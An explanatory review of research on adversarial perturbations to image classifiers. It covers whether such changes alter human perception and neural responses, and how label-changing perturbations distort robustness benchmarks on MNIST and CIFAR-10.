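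For attacks that aimed at any wrong label, the average perturbation usually resembled a negative of the original object. Adding it to the picture reduces the contrast of the features that identify the object. People saw only the perturbations, rescaled to make them visible, and chose from 20 classes. They named the original object correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The features also appeared, but more faintly, when the researchers averaged over networks without adding noise to the pictures.

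These features helped to fool the networks. Average accuracy on four test networks fell from 81.8% on the original pictures to 13.2% after the averaged perturbations changed each pixel by 0.02. An earlier paper, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), found that random noise of the same size did not affect the networks' decisions. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the perturbation that covered the object, accuracy fell to between 32% and 37%. When they kept only the part that covered the background, accuracy was between 61% and 69%, even though the background was larger.

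So ordinary perturbations can contain features that people recognise, but people recognised them only after the perturbations were averaged and rescaled. An averaged perturbation also isn't the minimal one for any single network, and adding a faint negative of a frog to a picture of a frog doesn't make the picture ambiguous.

Attacks aimed at a particular class came closer to the kind of change the ambiguity standard requires. A hen gained a larger, redder comb, which made it look more like a cock, and a Siamese cat gained stripes like a tiger's. This worked best for similar classes. For dissimilar classes, such as a car and a snake, there are many ways to turn one into the other, so different networks' perturbations tend to cancel out when averaged.

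### How closely do alignment and robustness go together?

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested a large and varied set of vision models with AutoAttack and compared the results with benchmarks of how closely each model matches human vision. On average, robustness was only weakly correlated with scores on these benchmarks, although a few benchmarks predicted it well. This suggests that how well alignment with human vision predicts robustness depends on how alignment is measured, and meaningful gradients are only one possible measure.

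*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model. More robust models generally had more recognisable structure in the gradients these attacks used. But robustness was a much better predictor of how much data leaked than a measure of gradient alignment was. If alignment were a good stand-in for robustness, it should have predicted leakage about as well.

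Salvatore and colleagues looked beyond individual gradients to the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They compared the main ways those inputs vary with the main ways natural images vary. For ordinary networks, the match was no better than chance. Networks with higher robust accuracy matched better, but even the most robust were only slightly above chance.

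## Do small perturbations change what people see?

Perturbations designed with image-recognition models can change people's answers, but the small ones that are enough to fool an ordinary model have only a tiny effect on people. A change of 2 brightness steps out of 255 shifts people's forced choices by about two percentage points. Much larger changes, designed with an adversarially trained model, can make most people name a different animal.

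Three different effects could count as changing what people see:

- A slight bias in forced choices. A person looks at two nearly identical pictures of a vase, has to say which is more like a cat, and picks the one that a network calls a cat slightly more than half the time.
- Ambiguity. A person looks at one picture and can't tell whether it shows a 4 or a 9.
- A clear change of category. A person looks at an altered picture of a dog and sees a frog.

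The standard proposed by Schott and colleagues requires the perturbed picture to be ambiguous to people. A slight bias in people's judgments is not enough, since it can occur with pictures that nobody finds hard to identify, and a clear change of category means that the perturbation has gone past the perceptual boundary.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2018. A perturbation designed to fool several models at once will often fool another model the attacker has never seen, so they optimised each perturbation against ten networks, hoping it would also work on people. To make this more likely, they gave the networks an extra first layer that blurs a picture towards its edges, much as human vision is less sharp away from the centre of gaze.

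Each of 38 people saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast random noise. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People could notice the changes, but with unlimited time they generally still saw the original class.

To test whether altered pictures cause errors only because they are harder to make out, the researchers included a control in which they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the perturbation's size and texture but broke its alignment with the object. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more errors with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence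 both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a brief-viewing experiment of the same design, also with 38 participants, and estimates the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another condition, neither of the two answers was correct. For example, people saw an image of an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than degrade the image. The bias was statistically significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

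Some of the effect remained without a time limit. When Veerabadran and colleagues let people look at similar cat and dog pictures for as long as they liked, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped perturbations. The researchers acknowledge that the adversarial perturbations may therefore have caused some of the errors by hiding important parts of the animals.

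### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess what a machine has mistaken a picture for. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to pick the machine's answers from a set of labels. The pictures stayed on the screen until people answered. Some pictures were abstract patterns or coloured static that networks confidently label as familiar objects. Others were altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures.

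In each of their eight experiments, between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this figure is a poor measure of how much people agreed. When there were 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine on two pictures and disagreed on 46 counted as agreeing. They calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would also count as agreeing by this method. The table compares the original figures with the average share of pictures on which people chose the machine's label.

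| Pictures | Number of labels | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns, with a random wrong label | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the machine's second choice | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, with all labels | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
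| Objects with misleading textures | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

People's agreement with the network also depended on which wrong labels they were offered. One pattern contains a bright orange curve, and a network classifies it as a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues offered people the choices lighter, missile, table lamp and volcano, all of which can include such a curve. Across ten patterns with labels chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the wrong labels were random, they agreed 49.8% of the time. This suggests that people given random labels had mostly been ruling out those that didn't fit an obvious colour or shape.

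The digit experiment comes closest to the ambiguity standard, but participants had to choose a digit other than the original, so their answers can't show whether anyone had stopped seeing the original digit. The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* reanalyzed the data and found that many people answered 8 regardless of the machine's answer, and that only 15.1% of participants did significantly better than chance.

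Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. They also doubt that people could find a gibbon in a well-known picture of a panda that networks mistake for a gibbon, because the perturbation is too faint. Their experiments show that people can often find a hint of the machine's answer when they look for one, but they don't show that the perturbations changed what people saw.

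### Side-by-side comparisons without a time limit

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used perturbations of only 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. They showed two altered copies of the same picture side by side, and both stayed visible until the participant chose one. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

- One copy of a cat picture made networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident. Participants chose the more cat-like copy.
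- One copy of a picture of something else had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. Participants again chose the more cat-like copy.
- One copy of a picture, such as an omelette, had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had one towards "truck". Participants chose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others.

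The omelette experiment has the strongest control. People's choices changed with the question, which would not have happened if they had simply picked the more distorted copy.

People's choices were biased in the direction the networks predicted. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, the bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above an even split in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points in the others. With a perturbation of 2 steps in the omelette experiment, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

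People would reach 52% if the perturbation determined their answer on 4 trials out of 100 and they guessed on the other 96. To reach the network's 85.3% in the same way, the perturbation would have to determine the answer on about 71 trials out of 100.

People can show this bias without finding the pictures ambiguous. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) explain in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still saw the original object clearly. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people one picture at a time and asked what it was, people made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

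People chose pictures with perturbations made using a vision transformer more often than pictures with perturbations made using a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed edges in the original pictures more closely, and people's choices were weakly correlated with how many edges the perturbations contained.

### Perturbations from robust models

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced a much larger effect by designing perturbations with adversarially trained models. They compared four versions of the ResNet-50 network, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

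The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards to interrupt visual processing. After a short blank, participants had unlimited time to choose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Some trials showed only a circle or a triangle, which let the researchers estimate how often each person answered at random and correct for it.

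For each photograph, the researchers searched for the perturbation within a fixed L2 budget that most increased the model's error. At a budget of 30, perturbations from the model adversarially trained with a budget of 3 moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. The models trained with budgets of 1 and 10 were both less effective than the one trained with 3, so a larger training budget doesn't always make a model a better guide to human vision.

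These effects didn't depend on a very brief glimpse. They remained largely the same when viewing times ranged from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

The 90% figure alone can't show that people saw a different animal. There was no "none of these" button, so if a perturbation had made every picture unrecognizable, people would have had to guess. Random guesses among nine categories would miss the original category 89% of the time.

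The targeted experiment rules out this explanation for many of the pictures. The researchers perturbed each photograph towards each of the other eight categories. At a budget of 30, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. As a control, they blended in a random photograph from the intended category, scaled to the same budget. Neither this nor targeted perturbations from the ordinary network had a noticeable effect.

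The method also worked on other starting pictures. People chose the intended category 51% of the time when the starting pictures showed the same nine categories but came from a different source, and 55% when they were arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. They chose it 70% of the time when the starting pictures were random noise, which contained no original animal to compete with the new one.

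To compare people with a model fairly, Gaziv and colleagues trained a second copy of the robust network from a different random starting point and gave the attack no access to it. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as the copy's. So when it was large enough to change half of the copy's answers, most of the answers people gave were still the original category. This gap is much smaller than the one between people and ordinary networks, but it suggests that the robust model's minimal adversarial examples usually don't reach the boundary where people's answers change.

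### Is a budget of 30 small?

Gaziv and colleagues describe an L2 budget of 30 as low. Each of their pictures contains 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so two pictures can be at most √150,528, or about 388, apart. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The researchers also estimated that people can still recognise objects reliably in pictures with random noise of size 30.

However, an L2 budget of 30 is large compared with those in most robustness tests, and it is ten times the budget used to train their most effective model. An attack within the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value can change an image by an L2 distance of at most 388 × 4/255, or about 6.

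If the attacker spreads a perturbation of size 30 evenly over the picture, every colour value changes by about 20 steps out of 255. A perturbation of the same size can instead change every colour value by about 77 steps within a square of about 58 by 58 pixels, or 7% of the picture. That is enough to redraw an animal's face. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a perturbation of size only 19.

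Two photographs of dogs can be far apart just because their backgrounds and lighting differ, so a perturbation can be smaller than the distance between natural photographs and still change what people see. Comparing a perturbation with random noise can also understate its effect, because random noise is very unlikely to produce the shape of an eye or a beak.

But the size of the perturbations can't explain the result by itself. The robust model's perturbations were much more efficient at changing what people saw than the ordinary network's, which had the same size limit and left people's answers almost unchanged. In Elsayed and colleagues' brief-viewing experiment, pixel values could change by up to 32 steps, yet people with enough time generally still saw the original class.

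### Did any of the pictures look ambiguous?

As the budget increases, people's average answers move gradually from the original category to others. At some budget, half the answers are still "dog". This could mean that every picture divides people evenly, or that no picture is ambiguous because half still plainly show dogs and the other half plainly show something else.

Researchers need many answers for each picture to distinguish these cases. Gaziv and colleagues required answers from only two people per picture, which is enough for averages over many pictures but not for measuring how evenly people split on any one picture.

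They also perturbed some photographs towards two categories at once, such as frog and bird. Ideally, people would choose each category half the time. The pictures often had recognisable features of both, although the results were not perfect. But an even split wouldn't prove that a picture was ambiguous, because everyone might clearly see the same creature with a frog's body and a bird's beak, and disagree only about which category to choose.

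*Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, by Harding, Rajivan and colleagues, came closer to testing minimal adversarial examples. The researchers showed people MNIST digits altered by an attack that changes a few pixels at a time until a network gives a chosen wrong answer. The attack is meant to change as little as possible but doesn't guarantee the smallest change. People had unlimited time to report whichever digit they saw. They identified 94.2% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 96.8% of the unaltered ones, even though the researchers had picked the examples with the largest changes. For this undefended network, adversarial examples made with few changes were rarely hard to read.

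A second group of 300 people saw digits altered by a single-step attack that changed pixels by an average of about 0.38, more than the usual MNIST limit of 0.3. Their accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 97.8% on unaltered digits. The experiment had no control with flipped or random perturbations, so people may have made more errors only because heavy noise makes digits harder to read.

People also rated how similar the altered digits were to the originals. With the attack that changed only a few pixels, they gave lower ratings when the changes were larger, but their accuracy didn't reliably change. So people can notice a perturbation without becoming unsure what the picture shows.

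None of these experiments asked people how sure they were of what they saw. The nearest measure is response time. People in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues tended to take longer to respond to adversarial pictures than to unaltered or flipped ones, which may reflect hesitation, but only two of those comparisons were statistically significant.

### People are harder to attack than models

An attacker can calculate a model's gradient for any picture and use it to change the picture in thousands of small steps towards a mistake. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's answer, so all these experiments used perturbations calculated on stand-in models. They could therefore reveal only the weaknesses that people share with those models.

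Attacks that need only labels don't solve this problem in practice. Boundary Attack may need 100,000 answers or more for one picture, and at two seconds each, 100,000 answers would take a person about 56 hours. The person would also remember the original picture and might answer inconsistently.

Models also look more robust when an attacker has to design perturbations on other models. The perturbations that Elsayed and colleagues made fooled the networks they were designed on almost every time, but fooled two other networks only 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the class and condition. If the researchers had tested only those two networks, they would have underestimated how easy such networks are to fool.

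A failed attack on people is therefore weak evidence that no smaller perturbation would work. A successful attack gives an upper limit on how large a perturbation has to be, as it does for models. Attacks that used ordinary networks as stand-ins for people suggested that people were almost immune to perturbations within a budget of 30. Perturbations of that size made with a better stand-in changed most people's answers. An even better stand-in might produce smaller perturbations that work.

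Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why their perturbations mostly failed when people had more time. The brain has many feedback connections that their networks lacked, and these may help people correct a mistaken first impression. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as easy to fool, but with perturbations that researchers can't find using networks without feedback. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

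There is evidence that unequal access does not account for the whole difference between people and models. Some comparisons reduce the inequality by testing a network that was not used to design the attack. In the omelette experiment, such a network still chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time, compared with 52% for people. Similarly, the second copy of the robust ResNet-50 needed only about half as large a perturbation as people did. But these comparisons still favour people, because the attacks were designed on other networks, which probably share more weaknesses with the tested network than with a person.

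Robust models are imperfect stand-ins too, as the chance-level agreement with people that Reznik and colleagues found indicates.

The ambiguity standard avoids part of this problem, because researchers can show people a model's minimal adversarial examples without constructing adversarial examples against people. But estimates of how far a picture lies from people's own decision boundary remain uncertain. If people have undiscovered weak points, that boundary may be much closer than it seems, and some pictures on it may look as arbitrary as the ones that fool machines.

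### Attacks on neurons in the visual system

In monkeys, researchers can measure directly how a perturbation affects neurons. Most of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. In *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed attacks aimed at primate neurons and found that the neurons were about as sensitive to adversarial perturbations as adversarially trained networks.

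These attacks also need a good stand-in model, and accurate predictions for ordinary photographs don't guarantee one. In the conference abstract *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Livingstone and Konkle (2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained, or robust, one. The two predicted macaque neurons' responses to natural images about equally well, but pictures designed with the ordinary network gave far weaker control over the neurons. The robust network tended to strengthen outlines, such as face-like curves, while the ordinary one mostly changed textures, such as fur.

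Another conference abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), similarly reports that pictures designed with an adversarially trained ResNet or vision transformer consistently changed neurons' activity in the intended way, with correlations above 0.8 at some recording sites.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, found a related weakness in models of the human brain. They fitted networks to brain scans of four people looking at photographs, then searched for perturbations that changed the predicted brain responses. An L2 change of 5, which a pilot experiment indicated people could not detect, drastically altered the predictions of ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks were much more stable. The researchers did not show the altered pictures to people in a scanner, so this was a test of the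 models only.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, did test their predictions on living brains, in three macaques. Each experiment took two days:

1. On the first day, they recorded the activity of small groups of neurons, typically at about ten sites, while the monkey looked at natural images.
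2. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the recordings. They then used it to design perturbations that would increase activity at chosen sites and leave the other sites nearly unchanged.
3. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered pictures, usually for 100 milliseconds each, and measured the difference.

The perturbations increased activity in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, where about 4 cover nearly all of a site's normal range. The intended effect was 2.6 times as large as the unintended ones. One site fired between 54 and 294 spikes per second for the original pictures, but averaged 514 for the altered ones. The model had predicted even stronger and more precise effects, so it was an imperfect stand-in for the monkeys' visual systems.

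The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, who suggest that many different patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to the same experience. The recordings also covered only about ten sites in a region with roughly 10 million neurons, so a large change at those sites wouldn't necessarily change what the monkey recognises. The researchers didn't test whether the monkeys identified the altered pictures differently.

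## What goes wrong when the allowed perturbation can change the true label?

A robustness test with a fixed budget assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes what people see. When that assumption is false, the test can count a model as correct for keeping its old answer on a picture that now shows people something else, or count it as wrong for changing its answer on a picture that people misread too.

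Researchers have demonstrated the first error on MNIST, where the usual perturbation budgets are large. They have also found the second on CIFAR-10, even though the usual budget there is much smaller.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues wanted the smallest change that makes people read a digit as a different digit, which is the distance ε*(x) from the argument for the ambiguity standard. To avoid asking people about every candidate picture, the researchers started from real digits of other classes, whose labels they already knew. Their L0 attack on an 8, for example, works like this:

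1. Take the training digits that aren't 8s and make copies of them, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted or resized. A 3 treated this way is still a 3.
2. Find the copy closest to the 8. In their example it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two digits differ by more than half the brightness range, and group these pixels into clusters.
4. Apply every possible combination of clusters to the 8. With three clusters there are eight combinations.
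5. Use a generative network to score how plausible each result is as a digit of its class, which saves people from having to inspect them all.

In the example, one cluster was enough to turn the 8 into a 3, and the other two were unnecessary. Trimming the changes this way halved their size on average. The successful L0 examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

The L∞ attack is simpler because the limit applies to each pixel separately. The program picks a nearby digit from a suitable class (a 1 always moves towards a 7 or a 4) and shifts every pixel towards it as far as the limit allows. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

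People then labeled the altered digits, mixed with an equal number of unaltered ones, and an attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Automatic attempts that changed people's label | Hand-made attempts that did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 55% | not reported |
| L∞, budget 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, budget 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Contrast probably explains much of the jump from 26% to 88%. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can fade full ink from 1 to 0.7 and darken blank paper from 0 to 0.3, so the old strokes are still more than twice as strong as the new ones. With a budget of 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the old strokes are only 1.5 times as strong. But even 0.3, the standard MNIST budget, was enough to change people's answers for more than a fifth of the digits.

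### Models that keep the old answer

The attack doesn't use any model, so the researchers could test many models on the same pictures. For the digits that people labeled differently after the attack, the table shows how often each model gave the same new label as people. All six models were 99% accurate on unaltered digits.

| Model | L0 examples | L∞ 0.3 examples | L∞ 0.4 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
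| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Defence designed for L0 | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every robust model agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. The undefended network changes its answer easily, but that alone does not explain its higher agreement. It matched people's new label on 80% of the L0 examples, while switching to one of the nine other digits at random would have matched about 11% of the time.

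Binary ABS shows how misleading the usual robust accuracy score can be. It has 60% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the pictures within that budget whose label had changed. The results also weaken the case for ABS, the model that came closest to the ambiguity standard, because it disagrees with people about many digits that the perturbation has turned into something else.

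The percentages for L∞ 0.3 are lower than those for 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to change a model's answer, even when it is enough to change people's. They are also based on few pictures, since the automatic attack changed people's label for only 21 of 100 digits at 0.3. Some entries test a defence outside its budget, such as those that test the network trained for 0.3 on changes of 0.4. In these entries the model disagrees with people, but that doesn't contradict the robustness claimed for the defence.

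To isolate the effect of robust training, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of otherwise similar networks at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often about the altered digits. Even those trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

The harm also extended to larger perturbations than the benefit did. A network trained against perturbations of 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against attacks of 0.3, but it did worse than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more to change people's labels.

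### A proof about the wrong label

The most striking case is a certified network, whose designers had proved that for 87% of test digits, no L∞ change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their automatic examples at that budget, including those that had not changed people's label. It gave the original test label for 96 of them, but its accuracy against people's labels for the altered images was 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made examples, that accuracy was 12%.

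These figures are about what we would expect from a model that nearly always keeps the original label. The automatic attack changed people's label 37% of the time, leaving 63% unchanged, and the hand-made changes did so 88% of the time, leaving 12% unchanged.

The proof correctly guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, but the designers took this to mean that the answer stays right. A better attack would not have exposed the problem, because the network has no adversarial examples of the usual kind around those digits.

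*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2022) shows an extreme case of this failure. Its attack lowers the model's loss on the correct label, instead of raising it, while changing the picture so much that it turns into noise. With pixel changes of 0.9, an undefended MNIST network kept its original answer about 75% of the time after one step and more than 99% of the time after five. Robust training is therefore not the only source of excessive invariance. However, Borji assumed, but did not test, that people couldn't read the pictures. Pictures in which people see no digit also don't count as invariance adversarial examples.

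### Why doesn't ordinary accuracy suffer?

These models were 99% accurate, even though a model that ignores the difference between a 3 and a 5 should do badly on real 3s and 5s. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how people prepare datasets. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so some features predict the label far better in MNIST than they would in handwriting generally. One is the number of pixels above half brightness, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST. Because most pixels are close to 0 or 1, an L∞ change of 0.4 barely affects that count.

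A simplified version of their toy task shows how a test treats such a feature. Two numbers stand in for a picture. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and people label the picture only by its sign. The second is 1 or −1, and in this dataset its sign matches the first number's 99% of the time. The L∞ budget is 0.99.

- A model that reads only the second number has 99% robust accuracy, since no allowed change can flip that number's sign.
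- A model that reads only the first number agrees with people on every input, altered or not. Its robust accuracy is 0%, because a change of just over 0.5 flips its answer along with theirs.

So the test ranks the two models in the wrong order. Training for robustness at that budget would also push a network towards the second number and away from the one that matters to people.

A model can keep its answer constant under every allowed perturbation and still classify the dataset correctly only if the classes are far enough apart. Goodfellow found that the closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes was 0.76 apart under L∞, so a model can hold its answer constant to a distance of 0.3 around both without the two regions overlapping. People would assign some of the pictures in between to a different class than the model does, but neither the training set nor the test set contains them.

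### A partial remedy

Tramèr and colleagues proposed filling those gaps with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures that keep their labels. Their program rotated and shifted each digit slightly in ten random ways, attacked all ten copies within the L∞ budget, and trained the network on the copy that fooled it most. The network had to recognise a 3 even when it was slightly tilted or off-centre, so it couldn't rely as much on the tidy layout of MNIST.

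High robust accuracy became harder to reach as the budget grew. The researchers regard this as a good sign, because at large budgets a model can raise its usual score by giving labels that people consider wrong. The networks trained with augmentation also agreed with people more often on the digits altered by up to 0.4, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

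It also works only for changes that someone knows in advance to be harmless. A slight rotation of a digit is easy to recognize as harmless, but listing every harmless change to a photograph would mean describing most of what people know about how objects look.

A smaller budget would make label changes rarer, but a model could still be over-sensitive to perturbations larger than the budget. The networks trained with budgets below 0.1 also suggest that even small budgets have some drawback. The researchers conclude that robustness within any norm's budget may never be enough to protect a model against adversarial examples in general.

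### When people misread the picture too

Those experiments all used MNIST, because no other dataset had models that could withstand large changes. Tramèr and colleagues expected photographs to show the same conflict once models for them became robust enough. They cited work in which L∞ changes of 25/255, well above the standard budget of 8/255, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that people misread some pictures perturbed within the standard budget. They trained a 366-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 million synthetic ones. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about 3 points above the previous record, and failed on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures.

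Three members of the research team assigned each of the attacked versions of those 2,629 pictures to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was a fourth rater of the attacked pictures.

The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid adversarial images were of two kinds:

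- About 39% were deceptive. The network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the picture now seemed to show a different animal or vehicle.
- The rest were ambiguous and showed no object clearly.

Average accuracy was 25% lower on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, and every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21%. The attack therefore caused most of the difficulty, although some of it existed before the attack. The network is 93.68% accurate on unaltered pictures, so about 632 of its 2,629 failures were pictures it misclassified even without an attack.

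These pictures came from a standard benchmark attack on a robust network, and nobody had designed them to fool people. This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations made with robust models affect people far more than those made with ordinary models. It also means that the budgeted test becomes less trustworthy as models improve. A budget of 8/255 rarely causes a labelling problem with an ordinary network, because the perturbations that fool it are usually meaningless to people, but an attack on a strong network more often has to change what the picture shows.

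The results are mixed for the ambiguity standard. People also misclassified or couldn't decide on some of the pictures this network got wrong, but at least one rater could still recognise the original class in each of the 1,902 valid pictures, which make up 72% of the failures. The network's minimal adversarial examples would be at least as close to the originals as these AutoAttack pictures, so people would probably recognise more of them.

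### Correcting the score

Bartoldson and colleagues proposed leaving invalid pictures out of the benchmark. Removing the 727 invalid pictures leaves 9,273. The network still classifies 7,371 correctly, so its score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The researchers also estimated human accuracy. On average, the three people gave the original class for about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures. They did not see the other 7,371, so the researchers assumed that people would classify all of those correctly. That puts human accuracy at 90.46% on the full test and 96.46% without the invalid pictures. Removing those pictures therefore cut the estimated human error rate from about 10% to about 4%, but the network remained about 17 points behind people.

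The human score is an upper bound because it assumes that people would classify all 7,371 unseen pictures correctly. If they misread 2% of them, the estimate for the full test would fall to 89.0%.

A more basic problem is that the human score was calculated from the same answers used to decide which pictures to remove. Removing pictures that people got wrong is bound to raise their accuracy on the rest. Measuring people's accuracy on valid pictures would require one group of raters to choose the pictures and a different group to take the test.

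The network's score, too, could only rise, because the researchers looked for invalid pictures only among its failures. Suppose an attack makes a horse look like a dog to people and the network still outputs "horse". The benchmark counts this as a success, and the picture is among the 7,371 that nobody checked. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this error on MNIST. The corrected score of 79.49% no longer penalizes the network for mistakes that people share, but it may still count as correct some pictures whose changes the network should have noticed.

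Three raters are also too few to settle whether any one picture is valid. Under the rule, one confident person could make a picture valid even if the other two saw a different animal. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% of their readers to agree, and a similar threshold might have made more pictures invalid. But a larger group might also have included people who recognised some of the 727. The raters knew CIFAR-10 well, and other people might have done worse on such small pictures.

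The human score also doesn't measure how robust people are because, as the paper notes, the attack targeted the network, not the raters.

### Is there a limit near 90%?

Bartoldson and colleagues had a second reason to think that nobody could reach 100% on this test. They trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the size of the network and the amount of training data:

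loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays. For ideal synthetic pictures that match real ones perfectly, the fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. A second fit turns the loss into robust accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The table applies both formulas. The first row uses the largest network and dataset from the main fit, and the second uses a network and dataset that are each 100 times larger.

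| Parameters | Training pictures | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 316 million | 100 million | 0.68 | 74% |
| 31.6 billion | 10 billion | 0.55 | 85% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.48 | 90% |

Training computation grows with the product of N and D, so the second row needs 10,000 times as much as the first for about ten more points. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

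The predicted limit of 90% is close to the human estimate of 90.46%. The paper takes this as a sign that both figures have the same cause, namely that about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer show their original class.

The match is suggestive but may be partly due to chance. The limit is 16 points above the highest accuracy they observed, and its exact value depends on the formula. They also fitted a second formula that handles poor synthetic data better, which puts E at 0.52 and the limit at 87%. The first formula gives 84% for synthetic pictures of the quality they actually had. All the networks had the same basic design and similar training, so part of E may reflect the method rather than the test.

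Invalid pictures don't put a strict limit on a model's accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues reason that people and networks can label such pictures correctly only by chance. But "correctly" here means giving the original label, and the certified MNIST network routinely did this because it kept that label almost regardless of what the picture showed. If a CIFAR-10 model scored well above people on the same attacked pictures, that could be a sign of excessive invariance rather than superior vision.

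Invalid pictures may also affect training. In one example, the weaker attack used during training turned a horse into something that could be a horse or a dog. Adversarial training then teaches the network to call it a horse. If this happens often, the flaw that makes the benchmark too harsh could also make the network too invariant. The researchers call their evidence for this preliminary.

### The best scores in 2026

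The CIFAR-10 record has hardly changed since that study. RobustBench still ranked the same network first in April 2026, with 73.71% robust accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first in June.

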